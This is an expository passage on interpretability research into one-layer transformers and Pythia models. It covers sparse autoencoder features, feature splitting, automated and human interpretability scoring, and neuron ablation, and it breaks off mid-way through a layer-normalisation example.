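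The direction of the Arabic feature has length 1, so the squares of its 512 coefficients, one for each neuron, add up to 1. Of these coefficients, 27 are at least 0.1 in absolute value, and they account for at least 27% of the sum of squares. The Arabic feature therefore differs both from a feature identical to a single neuron, which would have one coefficient of 1 and the rest zero, and from one spread evenly over the layer, which would have coefficients of about 0.044.

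The three largest coefficients are all negative, so when the Arabic feature is active, it lowers these neurons' activations in the reconstruction. The layer therefore seems to represent Arabic text partly by making certain neurons less active than they would otherwise be. Reading texts on which those neurons are highly active can't reveal this, even if one samples the activation range carefully.

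The Arabic feature, A/1/3450, also misses some Arabic text. It often doesn't respond to the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another feature, A/1/3134, is active instead. The tokenizer splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and A/1/3450 usually responds only to the second, while A/1/3399 responds to the first. The correlation between A/1/3450 and the test for Arabic script was 0.74 over 40 million tokens.

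### Ablating and pinning a dictionary feature

A dictionary feature that fits some category of text might still be irrelevant to the model's predictions. To check this, Bricken and colleagues ablated features. They ran the model up to the MLP layer, used the encoder to compute the feature's activation at every token, and replaced the neuron activations $x$ with

$$x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

before running the rest of the model. This leaves everything else in the layer as it was, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

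Ablating the Arabic feature in a short Arabic text made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting the full stop, which other scripts also use. The feature helped with Arabic at both moderate and high activations, and helped more at higher ones.

The measured effects of ablating a feature may be slightly too small. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the penalty on activity makes an autoencoder underestimate activations even when it has found the right directions. If it gave the base64 unit in the two-neuron example an activation of 4.5 instead of 5, ablation would leave activations of 0.3 and 0.4 in the two neurons.

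Bricken and colleagues also did the opposite and pinned features at high values. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, a sequence that even this weak model can continue. They then held the Arabic feature at its highest observed activation while the model generated text. The output matched their interpretation of the feature, as it did for the other features they pinned.

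In a one-layer model, pinning a feature at a high activation increases the logits of the tokens it promotes almost by definition, so the experiment mainly confirms that the logit weights are accurate. Ablation is more informative because it measures what the feature contributes to the model's predictions on ordinary text, where its activation is at normal levels.

### Hand-picked cases and the rest of the dictionary

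The features above are not typical. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked them to be easy to analyse, which meant choosing contexts that a program can recognise. Scripts are also probably easy for an autoencoder to separate, since a passage is rarely in both Arabic and Hebrew.

This selection affects the neurons too. Neurons 67, 470 and 489 were chosen because they most closely matched three rare kinds of text, so they are not a random sample of the layer. A harder test for the dictionary would start with the neurons that look clearest and search the dictionary for more specific features. The cases so far show that the layer has interpretable directions that match no neuron. The next section covers ratings of randomly chosen units, which are needed to judge how common these directions are.

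In a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, Neel Nanda describes a replication in which he trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model, with GeLU neurons. About 4% of the dictionary features consisted mostly of a single neuron, and another 4% consisted mostly of two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were spread more widely, with the ten largest coefficients accounting for less than 35% of the direction's squared length. Their coefficients were still much more uneven than those of a random direction, so individual neurons do matter. Nanda couldn't rule out that the true features involve fewer neurons and that the autoencoder adds noise to their directions.

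Some kinds of text can be represented by a single neuron instead of a direction spread across many neurons. Before the dictionary study, the same research group found a single neuron for base64 in a model with the SoLU nonlinearity.

Another worry is that the dictionary describes the Pile rather than the transformer. If Arabic text is very different from everything else, its activations might form a separate group in almost any network. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the individual weights. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its units responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of a context like code, and the researchers couldn't find convincing interpretations for these. Some dictionary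 features clearly come from the data alone, but training adds structure that the shuffled model lacks.

The best matches in transformer B's dictionary had correlations of 0.91 for the Arabic feature, 0.92 for DNA, 0.92 for Hebrew and 0.85 for base64. The median correlation was 0.72 over the whole dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched with neurons. The two transformers share an architecture and a training corpus, so this is a fairly modest form of agreement, but it makes it unlikely that the four features are accidents of one training run.

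Matching features can have quite different logit weights. The correlation between the logit weights of the two Arabic features was only 0.23, although both promote Arabic tokens. Two other features had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between their logit weights. Both respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citation codes, and promote the full stop that follows it. The full stop is the only token that both promote strongly. Their weights for the tens of thousands of other tokens look like interference, which obscures this shared prediction in the overall correlation.

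Later work makes it less certain that such matches are typical. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that autoencoders can learn different features when only their random starting points differ. It also mentions earlier studies that found consistent results across starting points for the type Bricken and colleagues used, which has a ReLU and this kind of penalty. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Evidence about a particular direction, such as the effect of ablating the Arabic feature on Arabic text, is therefore more informative than a good score for the whole dictionary.

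### Feature splitting

The smallest dictionary, with 512 units, has one feature for base64, A/0/45, which seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-unit dictionary has three, and the 16,384-unit dictionary has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Together, the three features in the 4,096-unit dictionary seem to cover the same tokens as A/0/45. A/1/2357, the one compared with neuron 470, fires more on letters. A/1/2364 fires more on digits and promotes much the same tokens, but with much lower logit weights for digits. This makes sense because the tokenizer would turn two adjacent digits such as "89" into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The model can use this to predict the next token better, even in a random string.

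The third feature, A/1/1544, was harder to explain. Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded particularly strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. A space is stored as the byte 00100000, so three spaces make 24 bits:

$$001000\;\;000010\;\;000000\;\;100000$$

These four groups are the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 writes as "I", "C", "A" and "g". The researchers then decoded the feature's top examples and found ordinary text in ASCII, the standard code for English characters. None of the top examples for the other two features contained such text. So a transformer with 512 neurons distinguishes base64 that encodes text from base64 that encodes other data, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

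Feature splitting makes it hard to say how many roles a neuron has. If we counted neuron 470's roles as the number of dictionary features that use it, base64 would count at most once with the smallest dictionary, up to three times with the next, and perhaps dozens of times with a larger one, even though the neuron stayed the same. The count would also depend on how large a coefficient has to be for a feature to count as using the neuron.

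Splitting a dictionary feature into finer ones doesn't change whether a neuron's roles are related. If a base64 feature splits into three, a neuron that responds to all three is no more polysemantic than before. Korean text and HTTP requests remain unrelated however finely each is divided. To judge whether a neuron is polysemantic, one can first group closely related features and then check whether the groups have anything in common. The features' directions can help with the grouping, since they are similar among the base64 features and among the Arabic features.

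Bricken and colleagues found that features can merge as well as split in larger dictionaries, which complicates this grouping. Their main examples of splitting are words in technical writing. The smallest dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem". A larger one has separate features for "the" in machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and for "the" in abstract algebra, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the largest dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

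The transformer might treat "the in algebra" as a unit, or it might represent "the" and algebra separately and the autoencoder might combine them because its penalty grows with total activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a large dictionary may learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square". If blue and square have perpendicular directions of length 1, representing a blue square takes a total activation of 2 with separate units and 1.41 with a single unit for the combination.

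The same calculation favoured the base64 unit in the two-neuron example, where the penalty was 5 instead of 7. That unit matched a feature we had assumed to be real, whereas the result here is an artificial combination of two simpler features. We can't tell these cases apart from a low penalty alone.

Bricken and colleagues accept that the penalty may push towards such combinations but suspect that many of them are genuine. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, its logits would be the sum of two general effects, one promoting words that follow "the" and one promoting words common in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics could promote exactly the nouns that tend to follow "the" in physics text. This would help the model predict text, so some of these features probably exist in the model.

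Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. Some units from a larger dictionary improved the reconstruction when added to a smaller one, because they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 units has a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the one with 768 units has nothing similar. A small dictionary can therefore miss one of a neuron's roles entirely, so a count of roles based on it may be too low even for broad categories.

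They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 units, to see whether these directions were combinations of others. A unit for Einstein broke down into parts such as scientists, Germany and famous people. Given only the descriptions of a unit's parts, a language model picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes one unit from another. In the GPT-2 case, the dictionaries also came from the residual stream, not from MLP neurons.

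Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. Shi and colleagues also apply this to the individual features in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would reveal an ideal set of features, but allowed that the "correct number" of features might not be well defined.

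*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes networks with 64 hidden neurons that learned three simple tasks, each depending on four bits, so the number of meaningful features had a known limit. When the autoencoder's penalty was strong enough, the number of features stopped rising as the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the size of the layer. The number kept rising when the penalty was very weak, and the features disappeared when it was very strong. Even where the count levelled off, it depended on the autoencoder's settings, so only comparisons made with the same settings were meaningful. For the one-layer transformer, this would support the claim that neuron 489 contributes to more features than neuron 470 in a particular dictionary, but not that either neuron has a particular number of roles.

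## Are dictionary features easier to interpret across whole layers?

Bricken and colleagues went beyond their hand-picked cases and compared the whole 4,096-unit dictionary with the 512 MLP neurons of the one-layer transformer to find out what a typical dictionary feature is like. The comparison is like-for-like because the dictionary and the neurons both describe the same activations.

### A blinded human rating

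Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's co-authors, rated 412 activation ranges from 162 dictionary features and neurons without knowing which kind of unit he was looking at. He scored each range against a single interpretation of the unit:

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the promoted tokens fit it? | 0–3 |
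| If some promoted tokens don't fit, do their logit weights differ clearly from those of the tokens that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The fourth question doesn't apply if all the promoted tokens fit, so the maximum score is 14. The researchers considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median range of a dictionary feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

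The rubric favours specific interpretations, but that can't explain such a large gap. A neuron that reliably responded to all non-English text might get no points for specificity and still score 11. But a score of 0, like GPT-4's low scores for GPT-2 XL neurons, doesn't measure how many roles a neuron has.

The sample is small, and ranges from the same unit share an interpretation, so the 412 scores carry less information than scores from 412 separate units would. Jermyn also helped write the rubric, and he may sometimes have guessed which kind of unit he was rating, because dictionary features are active on far fewer tokens than neurons. That could have affected borderline scores, but it seems unlikely to explain medians of 12 and 0.

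The interpretations fitted high activation ranges better than low ones. The researchers suggest that some dictionary features may point in a slightly wrong direction. Suppose such a feature picks up 95% of the signal for legal text and 20% of the signal for sports news. If both signals go up to 10, legal text produces activations of up to 9.5 and sports news up to 2. The feature's highest activations would come from legal text and its low ones from both, as with neurons that seem to have one role judging by their top examples.

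### Descriptions written and tested by Claude

To test more units, Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 2 write and check explanations of them, adapting the method that Bills and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL. Claude read 49 examples for a unit, along with the tokens that the unit promotes and suppresses most, and wrote a short explanation. In a separate conversation, it used only this explanation to predict the unit's activation on every token of 60 other examples, each nine tokens long. The score is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and real activations.

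The examples came from the whole activation range, along with random text and passages where the unit's top-activating tokens appear in other contexts. This makes the test more demanding than the one for GPT-2 XL, which used only top and random examples.

Claude predicted the activations of dictionary features significantly better than those of neurons, but this advantage depends on how the examples are weighted. Most of the features are active on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens, so the researchers had to include many more active examples than ordinary text contains. When they reweighted the examples to correct for this, many dictionary features scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less.

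The reweighted score penalises rarity as well as bad explanations. Suppose a dictionary feature is active on one token in 10,000, and its explanation identifies all of these tokens but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. False alarms then outnumber correct predictions by ten to one, and the correlation is only 0.30. For a neuron that is active on 46% of tokens, about the average in the random examples, an explanation with the same error rate has a correlation above 0.99. The original score, meanwhile, barely measures false alarms in ordinary text, so neither score is a neutral way to compare a rare unit with a common one.

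The choice of examples also affects the explanations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that explanations written only from the top-activating examples are often concise but miss much of what a unit does, while those written from examples across the whole activation range can be too broad to mean much. It also describes a dictionary feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. A score based only on activating text would underrate such a feature, as it would a neuron whose role is clearest from its output. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated scores to choices in the scoring pipeline, which is a reason not to compare scores from different studies.

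Claude also used its explanations to predict which tokens each unit promotes. For each unit, it saw 50 strongly promoted tokens and 50 random ones, and judged whether each could plausibly come next when the unit is active. It was right 74% of the time on average for dictionary features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy for the median neuron was only 53%, so a minority of neurons must account for much of their average lead over guessing.

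The researchers left the ten most promoted tokens out of this test because Claude had been given them when it wrote the explanation. Those ten could still have helped it predict the others, but the same was true for neurons. The autoencoder's training did not use the logit weights, so this test extends the separate check on hand-picked features to the whole dictionary.

### How much of the layer does the dictionary capture?

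A dictionary could have very clear features and still leave out most of what the layer does. To check, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the transformer's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. They compared this with the loss when every neuron is set to zero:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

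The 4,096-unit dictionary recovered 79% of the increase in loss caused by removing the MLP layer, and the 131,072-unit dictionary recovered 94.5%. As a hypothetical example, if the loss is normally 3.0 and rises to 4.0 without the layer, recovering 79% means that the loss is 3.21 with the reconstruction.

These percentages are probably too high. Setting all neurons to zero may disrupt the model so badly that almost any replacement looks good by comparison, and the researchers call the percentage an overestimate. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high values by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer. They also expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more features than the last.

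The dictionary cannot score higher than the neurons on this test, because the 512 neurons make up the whole layer and so recover 100% of its effect by definition. The dictionary's features are easier to describe, but they leave out some of the layer's behaviour.

### Dictionaries for Pythia

Around the same time, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained dictionaries for two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They mostly used the residual stream, where they compared dictionary features with individual coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. GPT-4 wrote the explanations and GPT-3.5 predicted the activations on a mixture of top and random examples.

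The dictionary features scored highest in the early layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the dictionary was hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features in later layers may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the scores did not measure.

The residual stream has no privileged basis, and Cunningham and colleagues found its coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions. Dictionary features that are more interpretable than those coordinates may therefore not be more interpretable than neurons. In an appendix on MLP layers, where they compare features with neurons, they report "mixed success". Their autoencoders found many units that were more interpretable than the neurons, but many other units never became active. In a dictionary with twice as many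 units as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, which would leave fewer usable features than neurons. Early layers were an exception, and the problem shrank when they gave the autoencoder separate encoder and decoder weights, as Bricken and colleagues had done.

A unit can also be more interpretable than the alternatives without being very interpretable. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features in their layer 1 dictionary, effectively a small random sample because the numbering is arbitrary. Their descriptions scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. According to the highest-scoring description, the feature responds to the number 5 and, at lower activations, to personal names and some nouns. A dictionary feature can therefore look polysemantic itself, even with a score of 0.57.

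### Controls with random weights

Bricken and colleagues also applied these measures to the transformer with shuffled weights, and the results depended on the measure. Jermyn rated the trained transformer higher. The shuffled transformer scored at chance on the test with promoted tokens, as one would expect from random output weights. But when Claude predicted activations, the shuffled transformer had the higher median score.

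Bricken and colleagues explain this by separating out single-token features, those for which the same token has the highest activation in all 20 top examples. The shuffled transformer's dictionary had more of these, and many responded to their token even at the weakest activations. Such features get very high scores because a description like "responds to the word *span*" is easy to write and apply. Among the remaining features, the trained transformer's scored higher than the shuffled one's, which scored about as low as ordinary neurons.

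A high automated score can therefore just mean that a unit does something simple. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found the same problem in deeper models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of several random versions of each model. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else. They also used the weights EleutherAI saved before training began.

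For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of 100 random features, then tried to use them to distinguish passages with the activating tokens marked from passages with other tokens marked. In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores were near chance in a control that gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, so that a word had no consistent embedding. The test was therefore not simply too easy.

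Why would a random network have features that a language model can describe? One possibility is that the features are already present in the token embeddings. If an embedding is a combination $Dz$ of feature directions, where only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W(Dz) = (WD)z.$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the feature directions from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few features remain active. An autoencoder could therefore find them in the output even though $W$ is untrained. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that a random MLP can make its input look sparser than it was. They leave open whether this effect or the preserved sparsity matters more in Pythia.

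Trained and random models did differ in how a feature's activation was spread over tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if all the activation falls on one token and four bits if it is spread evenly over 16 tokens. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, entropy tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way.

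None of this overturns the comparison with neurons, since Heap and colleagues didn't test neurons, and features of the residual stream may behave differently from those of an MLP layer. Their result affects the further inference that a feature with a good description is one the model learned to compute.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead, using the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The features of these restricted autoencoders were almost as easy to describe as those of ordinary ones. A language model given the descriptions could tell whether a passage activated a feature 88% of the time, compared with 90% for ordinary autoencoders. The restricted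 autoencoders also did about as well at changing a single fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

This restriction still leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction ($0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$). When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the share of variance explained by one type of autoencoder fell from 0.85 to 0.58, whereas the looser restriction only reduced it to 0.79. In another type, complete freezing lowered the score for changing facts from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Learning the directions therefore improves these scores, but an autoencoder can still score well with directions that are partly or wholly random.

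### Do repeated runs find the same features?

If dictionary features are real parts of a model, the same features should appear in separate training runs. In Bricken and colleagues' two transformers, features matched with a median correlation of 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. This supports the idea, but the comparison is somewhat unequal because each feature had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron only 512. Single-token features would also match in almost any two models given the same text.

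The comparison also changes two things at once, the transformer and the autoencoder. Learning how much depends on the autoencoder requires training it several times on the same model, and the 2025 study mentioned earlier found that the features can differ between runs. Takahashi, Inaba and Inui (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, point out that features are hard to compare between stages of a model's training if the autoencoder itself is unstable. If a dictionary has no feature for some concept, one also can't tell whether the model doesn't represent it or the autoencoder missed it.

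An experiment with artificial data suggests how this can happen. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover those features. When all features were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these recovered only three. Evidently, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data fairly well, so two training runs could learn different ones. The fourth type, which allows only a fixed number of active units per input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

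With more realistic data, in which some features were far more common than others, that type recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Common features are therefore likely to recur across runs more reliably than rare ones, although the artificial features were active independently of each other, unlike features in real text.

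A direction that recurs across random seeds isn't necessarily meaningful. In Nanda's replication of the work by Bricken and colleagues, more than half of the dictionary features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder weights, and on one input 95% of them were active together. The shared direction reappeared with other random seeds, which Nanda took as a sign that it belongs to the model, but he couldn't interpret it.

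A neuron's coordinates are fixed once the model is trained, so anyone with the model can look up the neuron in a statement like "neuron 470 contributes to the base64 feature." The base64 feature, however, may depend on the particular autoencoder used to find it.

### Factorising MLP activations into groups of neurons

Sparse autoencoders are not the only way to split a layer's activations into features. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) proposes semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which looks for groups of neurons directly in the activations of an MLP layer. Let $A$ be a table with one row per neuron and one column per token. The method approximates it as

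$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0,$$

where each column of $Z$ is a feature, with one weight per neuron, and each column of $Y$ lists how strongly the features are present on one token. The algorithm alternates between updating $Z$ and updating $Y$ to reduce the squared error. A feature can add to the reconstruction but never subtract from it as a whole, so each token's activations are a sum of parts.

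The older method, nonnegative matrix factorisation, also requires the weights in $Z$ to be zero or positive, so it cannot represent the negative activations of GeLU and gated neurons. It would also rule out features like the Arabic script feature in the one-layer transformer, because that feature's three largest coefficients are negative. The "semi" version allows weights of either sign.

Minimising squared error alone doesn't separate mixed roles, however. In the invented layer from the previous section, the two neurons had activations (3, 4) on base64, (3, 0) on HTML and (0, 4) on file names. Two features, (3, 0) and (0, 4), reproduce all three exactly, with base64 as the sum of both. But these features are the two neurons themselves, each with the same mixture of roles. The autoencoder could lower its penalty on activity by learning a third feature for base64, but that feature wouldn't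 reduce the squared error, which is already zero. How well a factorisation separates roles therefore depends on the number of features, which the researcher must choose in advance, and on any further constraints.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that in small evaluations, semi-nonnegative factorisation can find features competitive with those of sparse autoencoders, but that there are still few systematic large-scale comparisons.

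## What happens when a single neuron is switched off?

A neuron can be active on a kind of text without helping the model predict it. To find out whether the model uses a neuron, researchers ablate it, which means fixing its activation at some value, and measure how much worse the model's predictions get.

Researchers usually measure the effect of ablation by the change in the model's loss. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If ablation lowers that probability from 25% to 20%, the loss rises from 1.39 to 1.61. Researchers average the loss over many tokens and often report the increase as a percentage of the normal loss.

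### Zero or the mean?

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero on every token. An inactive ReLU neuron already outputs zero, but an inactive GeLU neuron makes a small constant contribution that later layers may have adapted to. Mean ablation therefore sets the activation to the neuron's average over some reference text instead.

When a neuron is switched off by fixing it at its mean activation, the effect depends on the text used to compute that mean. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on German text and 0 on English text. In a corpus that is half German, its mean is 2.5. Fixing it there would only halve the signal in German text and would add a false signal to English text. Fixing it at its English mean of 0 would remove the signal from German text and leave English text unchanged. If a neuron has two roles, its mean should be computed on text that involves neither of them.

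### Ablating a neuron with two roles

The invented chess and recipe neuron from earlier shows how ablation could establish that a model uses a neuron in two ways. Suppose the corpus has 2 million tokens, and that some of the recipes come from web pages with readers' comments underneath, on which the neuron is inactive. The losses in this table are made up as an illustration:

| Text | Share of tokens | Normal loss | Neuron ablated everywhere | Ablated only on chess | Ablated only on recipes |
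|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess notation | 0.1% | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| Recipes | 2% | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Comments below recipes | 1% | 3.10 | 3.14 | 3.10 | 3.14 |
| Everything else | 96.9% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Ablating the neuron raises the loss by 20% on chess and 2% on recipes but doesn't change it on ordinary text, so the model evidently relies on the neuron for both chess and recipes. This effect is hard to see in the average loss over the whole corpus, which rises by only 0.0018, or about 0.06%.

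The model's loss on the comments rises just as much when we ablate the neuron only on the recipe tokens as when we ablate it everywhere. This is because attention carries information from the recipe to the comments, and some of that information came from the neuron. The neuron does nothing on the comments themselves. If we had only ablated it everywhere, we might have inferred a third role, so it helps to ablate in one context at a time.

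If ablation had lowered the loss on recipes, the neuron's activity there would be interference. Ablation can't show whether two roles are related, so we still have to read the examples to determine that.

Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons context by context, but only neurons that seemed to have a single role. Neuron 111 in the smallest Pythia model responds to both "prime factors" and parts of German words, so it would be a good candidate for the same test.

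### French, Go code and US patents

Gurnee and colleagues expected that a model might reserve whole neurons for properties that hold throughout a text, such as its language. Such properties help predict many tokens, so interference from other features would worsen many predictions. The researchers averaged each neuron's activations over a passage and looked for neurons whose average indicated the kind of text. They found neurons for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents, among others.

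The researchers then checked the activations token by token, since a neuron that responds only to French nouns would also have a high average on French passages. One apparent use of these neurons is to distinguish between uses of the same token in different contexts. For example, many programming languages use the word "return", but neuron 3,108 in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model is active on it only in Go code.

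Gurnee and colleagues ablated one neuron by fixing it at zero on every token. The loss rose significantly in the context that neuron responds to and barely changed in the others. Ablating a single neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. This would be consistent with larger models spreading the same work over more neurons, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The paper also doesn't specify which kind of text the 0.2% refers to, so the two figures may not both be for French.

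These results are good evidence for each neuron's main role. If the French neuron were equally important for Spanish, ablating it should have hurt the predictions on Spanish too. But an average loss, like an average activation, can hide a rare second role. Suppose the French neuron also helped with one English token in a million, and ablation raised the loss on that token by 2. The average loss on English would rise by only 0.000002, too little to notice. Gurnee and colleagues also drew their natural-language samples from the proceedings of the European Parliament, which lack many kinds of text.

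Some effects outside a neuron's main context don't indicate a second role. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, so ablating it might slightly raise the loss on an English article about Paris. Neurons can also be inactive on parts of their main context, as many of the neurons for programming languages are on comments within the code.

### A German neuron that later neurons depend on

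The loss increase from ablating a neuron includes the effects of everything later layers do with its output. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) separated these indirect effects from the neuron's direct effect for neuron 669 in layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. This neuron distinguishes German from English text with an F1 score of 0.97. Fixing it at its mean activation on English text raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

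To measure the neuron's direct effect, they ran the model normally and recorded the activations of all later layers. They then ran it again with the neuron ablated but put the recorded activations back into the later layers, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the logits changed. To measure the indirect effect, they recorded the later layers' activations with the neuron ablated, then inserted these into a run with the neuron intact.

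The neuron's direct and indirect effects were both large. Directly, its logit weights raise the scores of common German tokens, while their average effect on common English tokens is close to zero. Indirectly, the neuron allows neurons in later layers to detect and continue common German phrases.

A later neuron could do this in the same way as the "social security" detector described earlier. It would need two inputs, one from the German neuron and one from the start of a German phrase. Ablating the German neuron would then stop the later neuron from firing, even though the phrase's tokens are still in the text.

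Quirke and colleagues tested 189 sequences of three tokens. They placed each sequence after 20 random common German tokens to separate its effect from that of the surrounding sentence. Ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on the sequences, almost entirely through the indirect effect. But they had chosen sequences for which ablation had a large effect, and for which the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism exists but doesn't measure how much of the model's German depends on it. They also don't know whether the neuron contributes to other mechanisms.

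This makes neurons with mixed roles harder to find. Ablating the German neuron affects many different phrases, but the neuron has only one role, because its activation indicates German text in each case. If ablating a neuron raised the loss on ten kinds of text, we would still have to check whether it was active on all ten for the same reason.

Ablating a neuron can also have a large effect on predictions that the model could once make almost as well without it. Quirke and colleagues repeated the ablation on earlier versions of the Pythia model, which EleutherAI had saved during training. The model learned to predict the 189 sequences early on, when ablating the German neuron hardly affected those predictions. It gradually became dependent on the neuron, but its predictions of the sequences barely improved as it did.

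Quirke and colleagues suspect that a model comes to depend on a neuron it doesn't seem to need because the dependence reduces interference. If many phrases share neurons, unrelated text can partly activate the neurons for a German phrase. Requiring a signal from the German neuron would prevent many of the resulting false positives.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a more extreme hypothetical model in which 100 neurons each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Since the two rarely appear in the same text, the model could use a separate signal for the type of text to tell which of the two features is present. Ablating one of these neurons would then hurt predictions in both kinds of text.

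### When ablation misses or distorts an effect

A neuron can be very informative about a text without being important to the model. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons in the same small model that could identify German text with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point during training. Ablating most of them one at a time had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. Many also lost this ability soon after gaining it.

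But a small effect could also mean that other neurons supply the same information. Suppose that the model has to choose between two tokens, and that two neurons each add 4 to the logit of the correct one:

| Neurons intact | Probability of the correct token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 99.97% | 0.0003 |
| Either one alone | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| Neither | 50% | 0.693 |

Ablating either neuron alone raises the loss by about 0.018, but ablating both raises it by almost 20 times the sum of those two increases. Ablating one has little effect because the model assigns the correct token such a high probability that losing half of the evidence barely changes it, not because the other neuron compensates.

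Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that indicate a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person is alive. Ablating a single one of these neurons while the model classified people by these properties had very little effect. They suggest that the neuron may have been redundant because the model could rely on others, or that an earlier layer had already computed the answer and these neurons merely responded to it.

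Later layers can also actively compensate for the ablated neuron, which is called self-repair. One way to look for redundancy is to ablate several neurons together, but each additional polysemantic neuron has other roles too, so it becomes harder to tell which role caused the loss to rise.

Layer normalisation causes a different problem. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation (it also applies a learned scaling, which we can ignore here). Suppose the stream contains the vector (6, −6, 2, −2), where (6, −6, 0, 0) comes from one neuron and (0, 0, 2, −2) from the rest of the model. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 4.47, so the next layer reads

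$$(1.34,\ -1.34,\ 0.45,\ -0.45).$$

Without the neuron, the stream is (0, 0, 2, −2), with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the next layer reads

$$(0,\ 0,\ 1.41,\ -1.41).$$

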